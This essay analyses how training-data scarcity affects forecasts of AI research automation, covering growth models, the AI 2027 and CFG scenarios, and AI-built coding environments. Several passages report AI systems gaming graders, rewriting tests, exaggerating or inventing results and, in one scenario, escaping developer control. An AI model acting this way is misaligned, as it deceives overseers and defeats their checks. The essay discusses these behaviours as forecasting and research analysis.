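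This is somewhat surprising, because in the model itself, shorter timelines tend to go with faster takeoffs. Lifland explained to AXRP that both depend on how much capability a company gets from a given amount of compute and research. We'd expect a data shortage that reduced this capability to delay the automated coder and also slow the progress that follows.

Treating the two differently would make sense if automated coders largely solved the data problem, for example by building environments much faster than people can. That is plausible for tasks with a clear test of success, but less obvious for research taste, which the company still lacks when the automated coder arrives.

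Kokotajlo relies more openly on a large supply of environments. He considers poor data efficiency one of the two most plausible limitations of current AI, along with the inability to keep learning on the job. But he thinks AI might automate nearly all AI research without overcoming either. Developers could train much larger versions of today's models in far more varied environments with far longer tasks, and the models could learn from the experience of all their deployed copies. He kept the model's median for his own timeline and widened the uncertainty on both sides. His argument that today's methods might automate research would be weaker if such environments were slow to build.

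### Forecasts in 2026

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) simplified the AI Futures Model and used deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median date for more than 99% automation of AI research was late 2032, and most of its simulations had research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. METR concluded that AI could become extremely powerful even without fully automated coding or superhuman taste. But the forecast assumes that algorithmic progress continues at current rates, so it also depends on any improvements in data that have supported those rates.

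In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. For Lifland, about three months of new evidence had roughly cancelled out his adjustment for model mistakes and data. But faster progress in coding is only weak evidence that data won't hold back research taste, because AI companies have the most training data and the clearest tests of success in coding.

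In the AXRP interview, recorded before the April update, Lifland gave a median of two years from the automated coder to superintelligence and about a 20% chance that it would take more than ten. He still described data efficiency as part of effective compute, and he divided AI research into coding and research taste, with no separate category for producing training data.

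## Models that give data its own term

Cunningham and colleagues start from the same equation as other forecasters, but they treat training data as a separate input to AI capability. Their model can therefore describe a company whose algorithms keep improving while its data stays the same, which the AI Futures Model can't.

### The loop, step by step

The first stage of the model is the standard equation. Suppose that, with the same researchers, a 1% rise in efficiency adds 0.2% to the amount by which efficiency improves each year. On its own, that is far below the 1% needed for progress to accelerate.

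The second stage adds AI capability. Algorithmic efficiency and training compute determine how capable the AI is, and more capable AI helps to improve the algorithms. This is the core feedback loop. Its strength is the product of the elasticities along it, so one weak step weakens the whole loop. Progress accelerates if

direct effect of past progress + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

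If the direct effect is 0.2, as above, and both elasticities in the brackets are 1, the total is 1.2. Each 1% gain in efficiency then increases the yearly improvement by 1.2%, so the percentage growth rate rises slowly.

The third stage adds compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, and data. The two kinds of compute help with research, while data helps produce capability. As long as the amount of data is fixed, data isn't part of any feedback loop, so the condition for acceleration has the same form as before. But a shortage of data can make the elasticities smaller.

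### How scarce data weakens the loop

The damage from a data shortage depends on how well better algorithms can replace data. If they replace it easily, the shortage hardly matters, but if a company needs both, improving only the algorithms brings smaller and smaller gains.

Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for a similar problem, in which a training process depends on two algorithms and AI improves only one of them. Applied to data, the same formula would be

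1 ÷ capability = 1 ÷ (efficiency × compute) + 1 ÷ data

When data is plentiful, the last term is close to zero, and a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by about 1%. When efficiency times compute equals the amount of data, the same rise adds only 0.5%, and when that product is nine times the amount of data, it adds 0.1%. In the example above, the total falls from 1.2 to 0.7 and then to 0.3, so the acceleration ends even though AI is still just as useful to researchers.

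So a company could have what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, a period of acceleration that stops when some other part of the process falls too far behind. The length of the spurt would depend partly on how much capability responds to data, which they say still needs to be estimated.

Their data term is also a single number, so it doesn't separate quantity, quality and coverage. They leave the distinction between quality and quantity for future work, along with a version of the model in which data production is its own research sector.

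### Paying for more data

The next version lets the amount of data grow. A more capable model brings in more revenue, and the company spends some of it on data and chips, which make the next model more capable. The same diagram can describe the whole economy or a single company, and Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is clearly already running at the company level. Investors speed it up by funding much of the spending before the revenue arrives.

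The condition for acceleration, their equation 4, now has three parts:

core loop + revenue spent on training compute and data + revenue spent on research compute > 1

The core loop in this version equals the earlier product divided by one minus the direct effect of past progress. In the example where data has become scarce and efficiency adds only half as much capability, this gives 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.2), or about 0.63.

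To isolate the effect of data, suppose the company buys no extra compute. The strength of the data loop is the effect of capability on revenue multiplied by the effect of data on capability. By the formula above, 1% more data would raise capability by 0.5% at this point. If 1% more capability brought in 0.8% more revenue, the data loop would have a strength of 0.4. The total would then be just over 1, so revenue would have restored the acceleration that the shortage ended.

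This depends on an assumption that is easier to accept for chips than for experts. Cunningham and colleagues assume that when output rises by 1%, the company adds data 1% faster. A single company may manage this without raising the price much, but if every AI company wants the same few hundred specialists, much of the extra money will go to higher fees. If 1% more revenue bought only 0.5% more data, the data loop's strength would be 0.2, and the total would drop to about 0.83.

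It's also unclear whether an acceleration that relied on buying expert work would count as self-sustaining. Their definition excludes growth in human labour from outside, and ten times as many expert demonstrations would normally take about ten times as many expert hours.

The revenue loop is also slow, because a company has to sell its product, hire people, wait for them to do the work and then train on the result. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that AI progress can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the time each loop takes rapidly shrinks towards zero. Even if it doesn't, progress could still speed up for a long time.

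Burtsev finds a similar limit. In his model, even a company with enormous research capacity can multiply a small gain by only a fixed factor each time round the loop. If that factor is 1.5, the gain can grow by at most 50% a year with a one-year loop, or about fivefold a year with a three-month loop. He also multiplies the factor by the fraction of each gain that carries over to the next model, which human review can reduce. A factor of 1.5 would fall below 1 if reviewers could get through only 60% of what the AI researchers produced.

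### Data as a by-product of work

A company can get some of its data from ordinary work instead of commissioning it. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy where doing a job produces data about it. Each task goes to people or to machines, including AI, whichever is cheaper. Every unit of output adds to the data on that task, even if a person produced it, so workers gradually produce the data that trains machines to replace them.

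More data makes the machines more productive, with diminishing returns:

machine productivity = a constant for the task × data^η

The exponent η (eta) is between 0 and 1. In the simulations it is 0.2, so doubling the data raises productivity by about 15%, and doubling productivity takes 32 times as much data.

This gives little role to the bankers and doctors whom AI companies hire to write examples. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that such hiring may address a "cold start" problem, which matters only until AI can do the task at all. After that, ordinary use would supply the data. They show how to add to the model a minimum amount of data below which AI is useless at a task. But with η at 0.2, a task that AI must perform twice as well to be useful needs 32 times as much data before AI can start, so the cold start could be long and expensive for some jobs.

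If the stock of machines and computing is fixed, automation in this model eventually becomes very slow. The share of tasks that people still do shrinks in proportion to time raised to the power −η/(1 − η), or −0.25 in the simulations. If that share had reached 10% after five years, it would not reach 5% until year 80. Automation can be much faster early on, because the economy begins with a stock of old data. In one simulation, it slows only after machines have taken over about 95% of tasks.

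The result changes when people can invest some of the output in more machines. More machines produce more output and therefore more data, which makes every machine more productive. In this version of the model, output becomes infinite in finite time, even with steeply diminishing returns to data, though neither data nor machines alone could cause this.

This is an argument against assuming that the need for data will slow growth permanently. It is less relevant to a software intelligence explosion, in which hardware stays roughly fixed. The slow version of the model is closer to that case, but it has no AI researchers finding ways to learn from less data. Better algorithms make machines cheaper for every task alike, and research cannot change η. The model also allows productivity to rise without limit as data accumulates, so it has no equivalent of the human-quality ceiling.

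### Narrow and broad capability

A data shortage could slow AI's effect on the economy without slowing AI research. To allow for this, Cunningham and colleagues divide capability into narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, and broad capability, which helps to produce goods and services. Only narrow capability feeds back into research, so an acceleration requires only that this feedback be strong enough.

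For broad capability to accelerate as well, better algorithms have to keep improving it. The condition therefore gets an extra term, which measures how the effect of efficiency on broad capability changes as efficiency rises:

total for the narrow loop + percentage change in that effect for each 1% rise in efficiency > 1

Suppose the narrow total is 1.2, but the effect on broad capability shrinks by 0.3% for every 1% gain in efficiency, because the AI has few records of how people do most jobs. This lowers the total for broad capability to 0.9. After efficiency doubles once, algorithms would be improving about 15% faster than before, and broad capability about 7% more slowly. AI would still be getting better at medicine and accounting, but at a falling rate, while AI research sped up.

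Cunningham and colleagues think something like this is plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. They expect the first acceleration to come in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as software, games and mathematics. They admit that dividing capability into two is a strong simplification. A system built only to improve algorithms might find a way to learn from very little data, which would make the missing records of other jobs matter much less.

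Research taste also doesn't fit neatly into this division. AI needs it to improve algorithms, which makes it narrow, but it is as hard to score as many of the broad skills. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI gets better at routine algorithmic improvements but not at the major breakthroughs, which may depend on taste. In that case, a shortage of data on taste would weaken even the narrow loop.

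Farboodi and colleagues find a similar split in a different way. They divide the economy into a data-rich core, such as software, and everything else. Data from software work mostly helps with more software work, so the core advances faster. This may even delay automation elsewhere, because very productive software tasks attract machines and computing that other industries could have used.

The second effect, though, occurs in their formula only if the products of different tasks can replace each other fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution above 1). If people want medical care and software together, cheaper software makes automating medicine more worthwhile, but the weak flow of data out of the core would still hold medicine back. As long as some chain of shared skills connects every task to every other, machines eventually take over nearly all of them.

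### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues also check whether AI progress is self-sustaining today by estimating the three factors they multiply together: the return to research, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to efficiency.

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year and they assume that research effort has too. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale that combines results from many tests of AI models. Comparing scores with training compute gives a response of about 6.5, or roughly 4.5 points for each doubling of efficiency.

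They have almost no direct evidence for the last quantity, the response of research effort to capability, so they calculate how large it would have to be. The result is 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5), or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point must make AI research about 15% more productive. With a return of 1, doubling research effort doubles efficiency, which adds 4.5 points. Those points must then double research effort again, which they roughly would at about 15% each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise the company's research productivity by about 15%.

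For comparison, they estimate how much AI has raised productivity so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit to software engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

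On this evidence the loop isn't strong enough yet, but Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation "very rough". They think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit, and they note that making engineers four times as productive speeds up research by less than four times, since research needs more than labour. Both would push the true figure below 9%. But they expect the figure to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The recent effect could therefore be much larger than the average over 16 points.

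The 15% threshold is no more certain, because it relies on the 2024 estimate for pretraining. With Ho's tenfold figure for the whole process instead, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, so the 9% estimate would be high enough for acceleration. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

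The calibrated condition doesn't include data. Cunningham and colleagues left it out mainly to keep the calculation simple and because the revenue loops are slower. AI companies have also published very little about what they spend on data. But data still affects the numbers they use. Some of the yearly tripling in efficiency may have come from better data, and the 6.5 probably includes some of its effect too, since models trained with more compute have usually had more and better data. If companies ran out of good data, both figures could be too high.

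### Illustration: part of past progress was bought

Suppose that 40% of measured algorithmic progress, counted in doublings, came from data that companies bought from people, and that AI researchers can't produce more of that data. Only the other 60% then responds to research effort, so the return to research falls from 1 to 0.6. With the other values unchanged, the threshold rises from 0.15 to about 0.26. Each ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 26%, nearly three times the estimated 9%.

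The next table repeats the calculation for three estimates of algorithmic progress. Each percentage is how much research productivity must rise per ECI point for acceleration to occur.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | No bought data | 20% bought data | 40% bought data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15% | 19% | 26% |
| 3.5 times | 13% | 17% | 22% |
| 10 times | 7% | 9% | 12% |

Under the two lower estimates of algorithmic progress, the loop is too weak for acceleration whether or not data contributed. Under the highest estimate, a 9% effect would be enough if none of the progress came from bought data, but too small if 40% did.

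The illustration makes the pessimistic assumption that AI can't add to the data companies buy. Cunningham and colleagues think companies might be able to expand and automate the supply of post-training data, which includes most of what experts produce. If AI could fully take over that work, the return would go back to 1. Cunningham and colleagues are less hopeful about filtering pretraining data, which looks like a one-time gain. Companies don't buy filtering from experts, so the 40% doesn't include it. But if companies can't repeat the gain, its contribution should also be subtracted from the return.

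Revenue could also make up some of the difference. With an effect of 9% per point, the core loop has a strength of about 0.59, or 0.35 without the bought data. The revenue loops would have to add at least 0.41 with the bought data, or 0.65 without it.

### Illustration: data work stays at human speed

Data work could also limit how much faster research goes, whether or not research keeps accelerating. For example, if data work takes up 20% of research time and stays at human speed while AI makes everything else ten times faster, a project that used to take 100 days would take 28 days (20 for data and 8 for the rest), a speedup of 3.6. If data work were only 5% of research time, the project would take 14.5 days, a speedup of 6.9.

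If data work takes 20% of the time, doubling the AI researchers' speed again would save only four more days, and by Amdahl's law even infinitely fast AI couldn't raise the overall speedup above 5x. If data work takes 5%, the limit is 20x.

This calculation assumes that every project needs as much data work as before, which is wrong when other research can replace some of that work. For example, AI researchers might find a training method that needs fewer demonstrations, or work out which hundred examples would teach a model as much as a thousand. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with an elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 1 means that when other research becomes 1% cheaper relative to data work, the company uses 1% more of it relative to data work.

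| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup, data work 20% of time | Speedup, data work 5% of time | Limit with infinitely fast AI (20% / 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 3.6 | 6.9 | 5 / 20 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 8.1 | 25 / 400 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 8.9 | None |
| 2 | 8.2 | 9.6 | None |

Even modest substitution raises the limit greatly, and at an elasticity of 1 or more there is no limit. The estimate of 3.6 is therefore reasonable only when projects need a fixed amount of human data, which is most likely for gaps in coverage.

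The 3.6 can also be too high. In the 28-day project, data work takes up 71% of the time instead of 20%, so the company has to do more than three times as much of it per month. It can do this if its data workers used to spend most of their time waiting for the researchers, or if the researchers can help them. But if the work requires surgeons who were already busy full time, and the project still needs as many hours from them, it won't finish any sooner.

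## How scenario stories depict data workers and synthetic environments

Scenario writers describe AI progress month by month, so they have to decide who makes the training data, what it costs, and when AI takes over that work. This makes their assumptions about data easier to see than a growth model's, but often no better supported. Lifland told AXRP that he and his *AI 2027* co-authors tried to get the most important points right, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely.

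He also said that the story follows the team's numbers only loosely. The takeoff forecast helped them decide how far apart to put the milestones, but it was mainly an explanation of their reasoning. Making the takeoff twice as slow would have meant rewriting much of the story, so they changed little. In November 2025, the team added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their median dates were somewhat later. We can learn more from the order of events in a scenario, and the reasons for it, than from its dates.

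### From paid recordings to AI-built environments

OpenBrain, the story's fictional AI company, trains Agent-1 in late 2025. The model is especially good at AI research because OpenBrain has concentrated on those skills, can train it on the company's own large codebases, and can easily automate feedback on coding. OpenBrain fills smaller gaps one at a time. If a model is weak in an obscure programming language, the company generates synthetic examples in that language. To help the model fit into an office, it develops a curriculum for using the messaging program Slack.

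By January 2027, much of the effort goes into long tasks. Lifland recalled on AXRP that when the project began, Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except tasks with many steps, so this was the main skill left to train. Agent-2 learns partly from synthetic data that OpenBrain filters for quality, for example by keeping only answers that pass a check. It also practises on video games, coding challenges and research tasks, and trains each day on data that the previous day's version generated.

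In AI 2027, OpenBrain still pays people to record themselves doing long tasks. The scenario's *Footnotes* put the cost at about $4 billion a year, for the equivalent of 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour. Together they work 40 million hours a year, enough for a million recordings if the average task takes a 40-hour week. The annual cost is small compared with the $100 billion the company had spent on its data centres by late 2025.

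Such recordings could teach Agent-2 how an accountant or an engineer gets through a long project. They are less likely to improve its research taste, which matches that of a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff, because few people could demonstrate anything better. The secret group that knows what Agent-2 can do includes 140 members of the team that makes the company's AI more capable. If all of them recorded every working hour, they would produce 280,000 hours a year, less than 1% of the outside workers' output.

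In the scenario "AI 2027", OpenBrain's Agent-2 model takes over most of the work of producing training data in March 2027. Three huge data centres full of Agent-2 copies produce synthetic data, while another two update the model. Synthetic data is plentiful in this story but takes a lot of computing power to make, and OpenBrain uses more data centres to produce it than to train on it.

With the help of new algorithms, the company then builds Agent-3, a superhuman coder. The company runs enough copies to match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but algorithmic progress becomes only four times faster. One reason is that research taste is still hard to train, because feedback takes longer and there is less data.

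OpenBrain's solution is to have its AI coders build better environments. The old ones gave a model some GPUs (the chips that run AI models) and instructions for experiments, then scored it as an engineer. In the new ones, a thousand copies of the model work together on research challenges with a few hundred GPUs and an internet connection, and more impressive progress earns a higher score. In June, the best human researchers still contribute some taste and planning that the models lack, but by September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. The paid workers don't appear again between January and September.

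### The gap in learning efficiency

In *AI 2027*, the change that could matter most for data also comes in September, when models become more efficient learners. Until then, general-purpose models have needed far more data and compute than people to learn the same skills. Thousands of Agent-3 copies narrow the gap by finding better algorithms, until Agent-4 needs only about 4,000 times as much compute as a human brain.

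The team estimates that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or roughly 10^24 by the age of 30. If Agent-4 needs 4,000 times as many, it would take 4 × 10^27 operations to match one person and 4 × 10^28 to acquire ten human lifetimes of knowledge. The larger training run takes about three weeks on a large part of OpenBrain's chips.

This calculation covers only compute. Ten lifetimes of experience would be enough to train Agent-4 if it does 4,000 times as much calculation on each example as a brain does, but it would take 40,000 lifetimes if it instead needs 4,000 times as many examples. The story doesn't specify which is the case or where the examples come from. By this point, OpenBrain's main constraint is compute for experiments, and the shortage of data on research taste is no longer part of the plot.

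In AI 2027, a data shortage returns briefly when AI spreads through the economy. In one ending, the superintelligent Agent-5 has only a few months of real-world experience in most professions. According to a footnote, it compensates by having read every book, reasoning brilliantly and learning faster than any human, so people stay ahead for only a short time in a few niche skills. In terms of Davidson's three phases, this explanation addresses the missing coverage during broad deployment. It holds only if Agent-5 is extremely sample-efficient, which the September calculation doesn't establish.

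*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's next scenario, recommends a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action, so the delay has little to do with data and is not a forecast of slower technical progress. The plan also makes all AI research public. If that included abandoned experiments, every company would have more examples of research judgement to train on.

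### Five scenarios with different assumptions

*The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), contains five scenarios meant to help policymakers prepare for different futures. Each starts from a list of assumptions, some of them about data. In the Plateau scenario, synthetic data is costly and ineffective. In Take-off, current models are already good enough at reasoning, coding and producing synthetic data to start improving their own training.

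CFG starts from these assumptions, so neither story is evidence for them. *Take-off* also isn't independent support for *AI 2027*, since Kokotajlo, Lifland and Davidson gave CFG input or feedback.

In Take-off, AI helps make training data starting in 2025. Companies train each new model on the reasoning of older ones, so it doesn't have to find the same solutions by trial and error. For tasks without a clear right answer, such as writing, models rate each other's work using rubrics. Companies also pay office workers large sums to record their screens and keystrokes and add notes on what they're doing.

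In one scenario, AI has doubled the pace of algorithmic development by mid-2026, but overall innovation is only 1.5 times faster because experiments need compute. Companies are also short of data on how AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, deal with the unexpected problems of real use, so they offer customers discounts in exchange for data from their interactions. An agent that gets a pizza order wrong, for instance, produces a useful example for training the next model.

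In one scenario, AI agents develop research taste in 2027. The leading American and Chinese companies train them on exhaustive logs of past research, and the agents gradually learn to recognise promising ideas by predicting how old experiments turned out. Research goes three times as fast as before, and by the summer of 2028 AI systems run nearly all of it, including most of their own training.

In the year the agents acquire taste, FrontierAI, the leading American company, keeps its latest model for internal use. It therefore gets no customer data on the model it most wants to improve, although such data was very scarce a year earlier. The company might no longer need this data if AI research is the only skill that matters for the moment, but CFG doesn't make that argument.

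In Plateau, companies start running out of good internet text in late 2025. They put most of their computing power into reinforcement learning with automatic graders, which range from calculus checkers to scripts that confirm an online order. Coding agents build many of these graders. Models improve remarkably at tightly defined tasks, but every field needs its own grader, and models often learn to trick the grader instead of mastering the task. AI-built graders are often easier to trick. By late 2026, progress has slowed further, and nobody has found a way to get much more out of the same data.

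Data may not be a permanent limit in Plateau. In 2027, FrontierAI gambles on a training run with five times as much compute as any earlier public model and a new mixture of text prediction and reinforcement learning. In one ending, the resulting model is only slightly better. In the other, it can work reliably for much longer, even though nobody has solved the data shortage beforehand.

The other three scenarios include less about data, and mostly use it to support the plot. In Big AI, companies offer discounts for user data, which fits a story about a few companies that control access to customers. China's production of synthetic data falters because it lacks chips. In Diplomacy, each model makes better synthetic data for its successor, but models also learn to cheat in training. This sets up a later incident in which a model escapes its developer's control.

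In one ending of Arms race, developers can improve a model with a small set of carefully chosen examples by around 2029, using large amounts of computing to work out exactly which knowledge the model lacks. That would be a major advance in data efficiency, but it matters in the story because it makes arms control harder, since inspectors can't distinguish this kind of work from ordinary customer use.

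The table compares the six scenarios. A dash means that the scenario has no clear answer.

| Scenario | Who makes the data | When AI takes over | Cost | Quality check | Role in the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Paid workers, company engineers, then AI | Mostly by March 2027 | $4 billion a year for recordings, plus three data centres for synthetic data | Filters and automatic scores, later how impressive the research is | Gives AI the skills it needs to take over research |
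| CFG, Take-off | Office workers, customers and older models | Gradually from 2025, mostly by 2028 | Large payments to workers, discounts for customers | AI raters with rubrics, results of past experiments | Keeps self-improvement going |
| CFG, Plateau | People and coding agents | Only in part | High for synthetic data | Software graders, which models trick | Stops rapid progress |
| CFG, Big AI | Customers | – | Discounts | – | Helps the largest companies stay ahead |
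| CFG, Diplomacy | Older models | From the start | – | Automatic tests, which models sometimes rewrite | Makes AI more capable and harder to control |
| CFG, Arms race | – | – | Large amounts of computing | Careful selection of examples | Makes secret training hard to detect |

### Does automated coding make good environments cheap?

The two fast scenarios depend on AI being able to produce good training environments once it can write nearly all the code. *AI 2027* covers this step in one sentence, but the team's numerical supplement allows for it taking years of human-equivalent work. *Take-off* has no single moment when AI gains this ability, but its AI systems are managing their own training by 2028.

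Part of the reasoning is sound. An environment is mostly software, so a fast, cheap coder would remove much of the cost of building one. The coder could also write hundreds of variations on a task and look for bugs in the grader.

OpenBrain had trouble with research taste because feedback was slow and data was scarce, and neither problem comes from a shortage of programmers. Better code might make an experiment somewhat more efficient, but the company still has to run it. A perfect programmer also doesn't automatically know which of two research plans is better.

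Running the new environments would also be expensive. Suppose each attempt at a research challenge uses 300 GPUs for a week. A million GPUs could then run about 3,300 attempts at a time, or roughly 14,000 a month. If the training method compares eight attempts at each challenge, that's fewer than 1,800 challenges a month. This might be plenty for a model that learns a lot from each one, but current models usually need far more practice than people do. Writing the environments would cost little by comparison. Smaller experiments would use fewer GPUs, but OpenBrain would have to know that their lessons still hold at full scale.

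Scoring is an even bigger problem, because someone or something has to decide how impressive a piece of research is, and *AI 2027* shows why this is hard. In April, Agent-3 sometimes uses statistical tricks to make unimpressive results look exciting. Before its honesty training, it sometimes invents data. People need several days to check one day of its work. A grader that rewards impressive research could easily reward these habits too.

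In AI 2027, poor grading makes the AI dishonest but doesn't stop it from becoming an excellent researcher. It does hold back alignment research, which aims to make AI pursue the goals its developers intended. A footnote describes Agent-3 as worse at alignment than at making AI more capable, because it has had very little training in alignment and the skill is harder to train. In one ending, about ten human alignment researchers have many copies of Agent-3 that can code experiments quickly, but they are still short of human judgement because they can't trust Agent-3 to tell good solutions from ones that only look good.

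There is a reasonable case for treating the two kinds of research differently. A company can test a claim that a new algorithm trains better models with less compute, and a false claim will eventually fail. A model that only appears to share its developer's goals, however, might pass every test. But testing works much better for a finished improvement than for a choice between research directions that may take months to produce results. Choosing directions is a large part of the research taste that OpenBrain still lacks in March.

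Take-off has a more specific answer to the grading problem. The company has logs of how its past experiments turned out, so it can score an agent's predictions immediately, without rerunning them. This is a better argument than the promise of more code, but the logs include only experiments that researchers chose to run, so they contain less evidence about ideas nobody tried.

Take-off also depicts unreliable grading. In 2026, AI judges favour models that please them and agents exaggerate their experimental results, and both habits start to affect training. A year later, the companies have agents with excellent research taste, but CFG doesn't explain how they fixed the grading. Known results from old experiments might have corrected some of the exaggeration, but Take-off doesn't connect the two.

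In Plateau, coding agents also make graders easy to produce, but this doesn't lead to an intelligence explosion. CFG doesn't explain why AI-built graders would be easier to trick than human-built ones. One possible reason is that the model writing the grader and the model being graded have similar blind spots. If so, many graders might contain the same mistake, and the company would still need people to find it.

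The fast and slow scenarios therefore make similar assumptions about the price of code. They differ on whether the scores are accurate and whether skills learned in one environment carry over to other tasks. A developer with cheap environments and accurate scores could train a model in one skill after another even if little carried over, though this would take more compute. If the scores were inaccurate, training in more environments could make the model better at cheating.

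### The depicted 2025 and 2026

As of October 2026, we can compare the early parts of these scenarios with events, though OpenBrain's automated environment building is still five months away. Take-off predicted well how companies would get data for office work. OpenAI's reported hiring of former investment bankers resembles the scenario's recorded workflows, and training with AI raters and rubrics has become a real technique.

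Anthropic, however, still uses contract workers to choose between answers, and the prices that Barber and Denain collected suggest that useful coding models had not yet made good tasks cheap. This is only weak evidence against *AI 2027*, because in that story environments become quick to build only after an AI coder surpasses the best human engineers. But it does suggest that helping engineers write code faster isn't enough by itself to make good tasks cheap, because designing them also takes expert time.

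Plateau's timing looks worse, because progress in that scenario has largely flattened by late 2026, whereas real models improved quickly enough that in April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts for automated coding earlier. Progress on coding and mathematics wouldn't contradict Plateau's claim about graders, because automatic checks work best in those areas. A better test of the claim would be whether models trained in AI-built environments also improve at work that no automatic check can score.

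## How far AI can build its own training environments

In both *AI 2027* and CFG's Take-off scenario, AI builds most of its own training environments soon after it becomes an excellent coder. Researchers have since tested parts of this idea, mostly by having AI turn public software projects into repair exercises. AI can now do much of the building, at a larger scale than people could by hand. But people still write the code it starts from, decide which skills are worth training, and look for flaws that automatic checks miss.

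### The steps for one coding task

On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, users report bugs in posts called issues. A developer then submits a fix, called a pull request, often with tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to turn such pull requests into RL environments for the Chinese company Alibaba. The issue serves as the task, the developer's fix proves that a solution exists, and the tests help to grade other attempts.

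The first step in building an environment is to find a skill the model lacks. Running a model on many tasks and counting its failures is easy to automate, but deciding which failures reveal a weakness worth fixing is harder, and people still do most of it. Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments for AI labs, advertises for engineers who can find important gaps in the best models' abilities and work out why the models fail. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a very heavy user of coding agents may be better at this than an AI researcher. Chen and colleagues collected 33.3 million pull requests without looking for particular gaps, then filtered them down to about a million, for example by removing very large changes and those without tests.

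The next step is to write the task description. For most tasks in *SWE-Universe*, a person had already written one when reporting the bug. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), a team of AI agents instead produces the problem statement, along with the tests and the software environment. But errors in a description can be hard to notice. Chen and colleagues found that some of their tasks were ambiguous or incomplete, and that some tests didn't match the description. A model could follow such a description exactly and still fail.

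AI now does most of the third step, building the software around the task. The agent gets a copy of the project, installs the programs it depends on, and works out how to run it. This used to be slow manual work, because every project has its own requirements. Chen and colleagues' agent produced a working environment and grader for 75.9% of the candidates linked to issues. On a separate test of 320 pull requests, its success rate ranged from 57.5% for projects in C and C++ to about 85% for those in Python. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report for a language model from China, describes a similar process that built more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages.

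Replicas of commercial software are harder to make because the builder can't download the original. A researcher at an AI lab complained to Barber and Denain that people often have AI write copies of websites that turn out buggy and useless for training.

The fourth step is to write the grader. In *SWE-Universe*, the agent writes a script that must fail on the buggy version of the project and pass on the fixed one. The script can run the developer's tests or new ones the agent writes. If the script gives the wrong result on either version, the agent tries again. These retries raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94% on one set of pull requests.

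A script can get both results right without testing anything, for instance by searching the code for a phrase from the developer's fix. Chen and colleagues had an AI model inspect each script for such shortcuts. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the builder, 85% of the scripts told the two versions apart, but only 77.8% did so without a shortcut, so about one in twelve of the scripts that appeared to work relied on one. Human builders don't get graders right immediately either. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to stop models from cheating.

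The fifth step is to check that the task is solvable and hard enough. The developer's fix already shows that a repair is possible. If nobody has solved the task and the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so builders ask another person to solve it without seeing the answer. To measure difficulty, they have the model attempt the task. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

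AI can also adjust the difficulty of tasks. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) describes a system that decides whether to make an existing task harder, easier or more varied, depending on what the current model can do. The artificial bugs in *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) were harder for models than the real ones in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of 500 software problems that people have checked. The artificial bugs were almost as hard as tasks designed by human experts. But models also fail tasks that are unclear or unfair, so a low success rate doesn't prove that a task is good.

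Chen and colleagues built an AI judge to find bad tasks, and it agreed with human labels 78.7% of the time. Even an imperfect judge can help. If 30% of tasks are flawed and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones, discarding every task it rejects would reduce the flawed share to about 10%, but would also remove about a fifth of the good tasks. That loss might be acceptable if AI can produce many more tasks, but the remaining flaws would be the ones AI is worst at detecting.

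The last step is to train a model in the environments and measure how much it improves. AI agents can run the training and the tests. The improvement is only meaningful if the test differs from the training tasks. For coding, developers usually measure it on real problems that people reported and fixed.

### The argument for early automation

Takeoff forecasters have two main reasons to expect AI to take over these steps early. One is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Transformer gives the example of mathematics, where AI can write many problems, keep the ones whose answers pass a check, and train future models on them.

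In software, an even simpler method is for an AI agent to delete part of a working program and have a model try to restore it. Deleting the code takes seconds, rewriting it might take hours, and the project's existing tests can check the result. The agent doesn't need to be able to write the missing part itself, so in principle it can set problems harder than any it could reliably solve.

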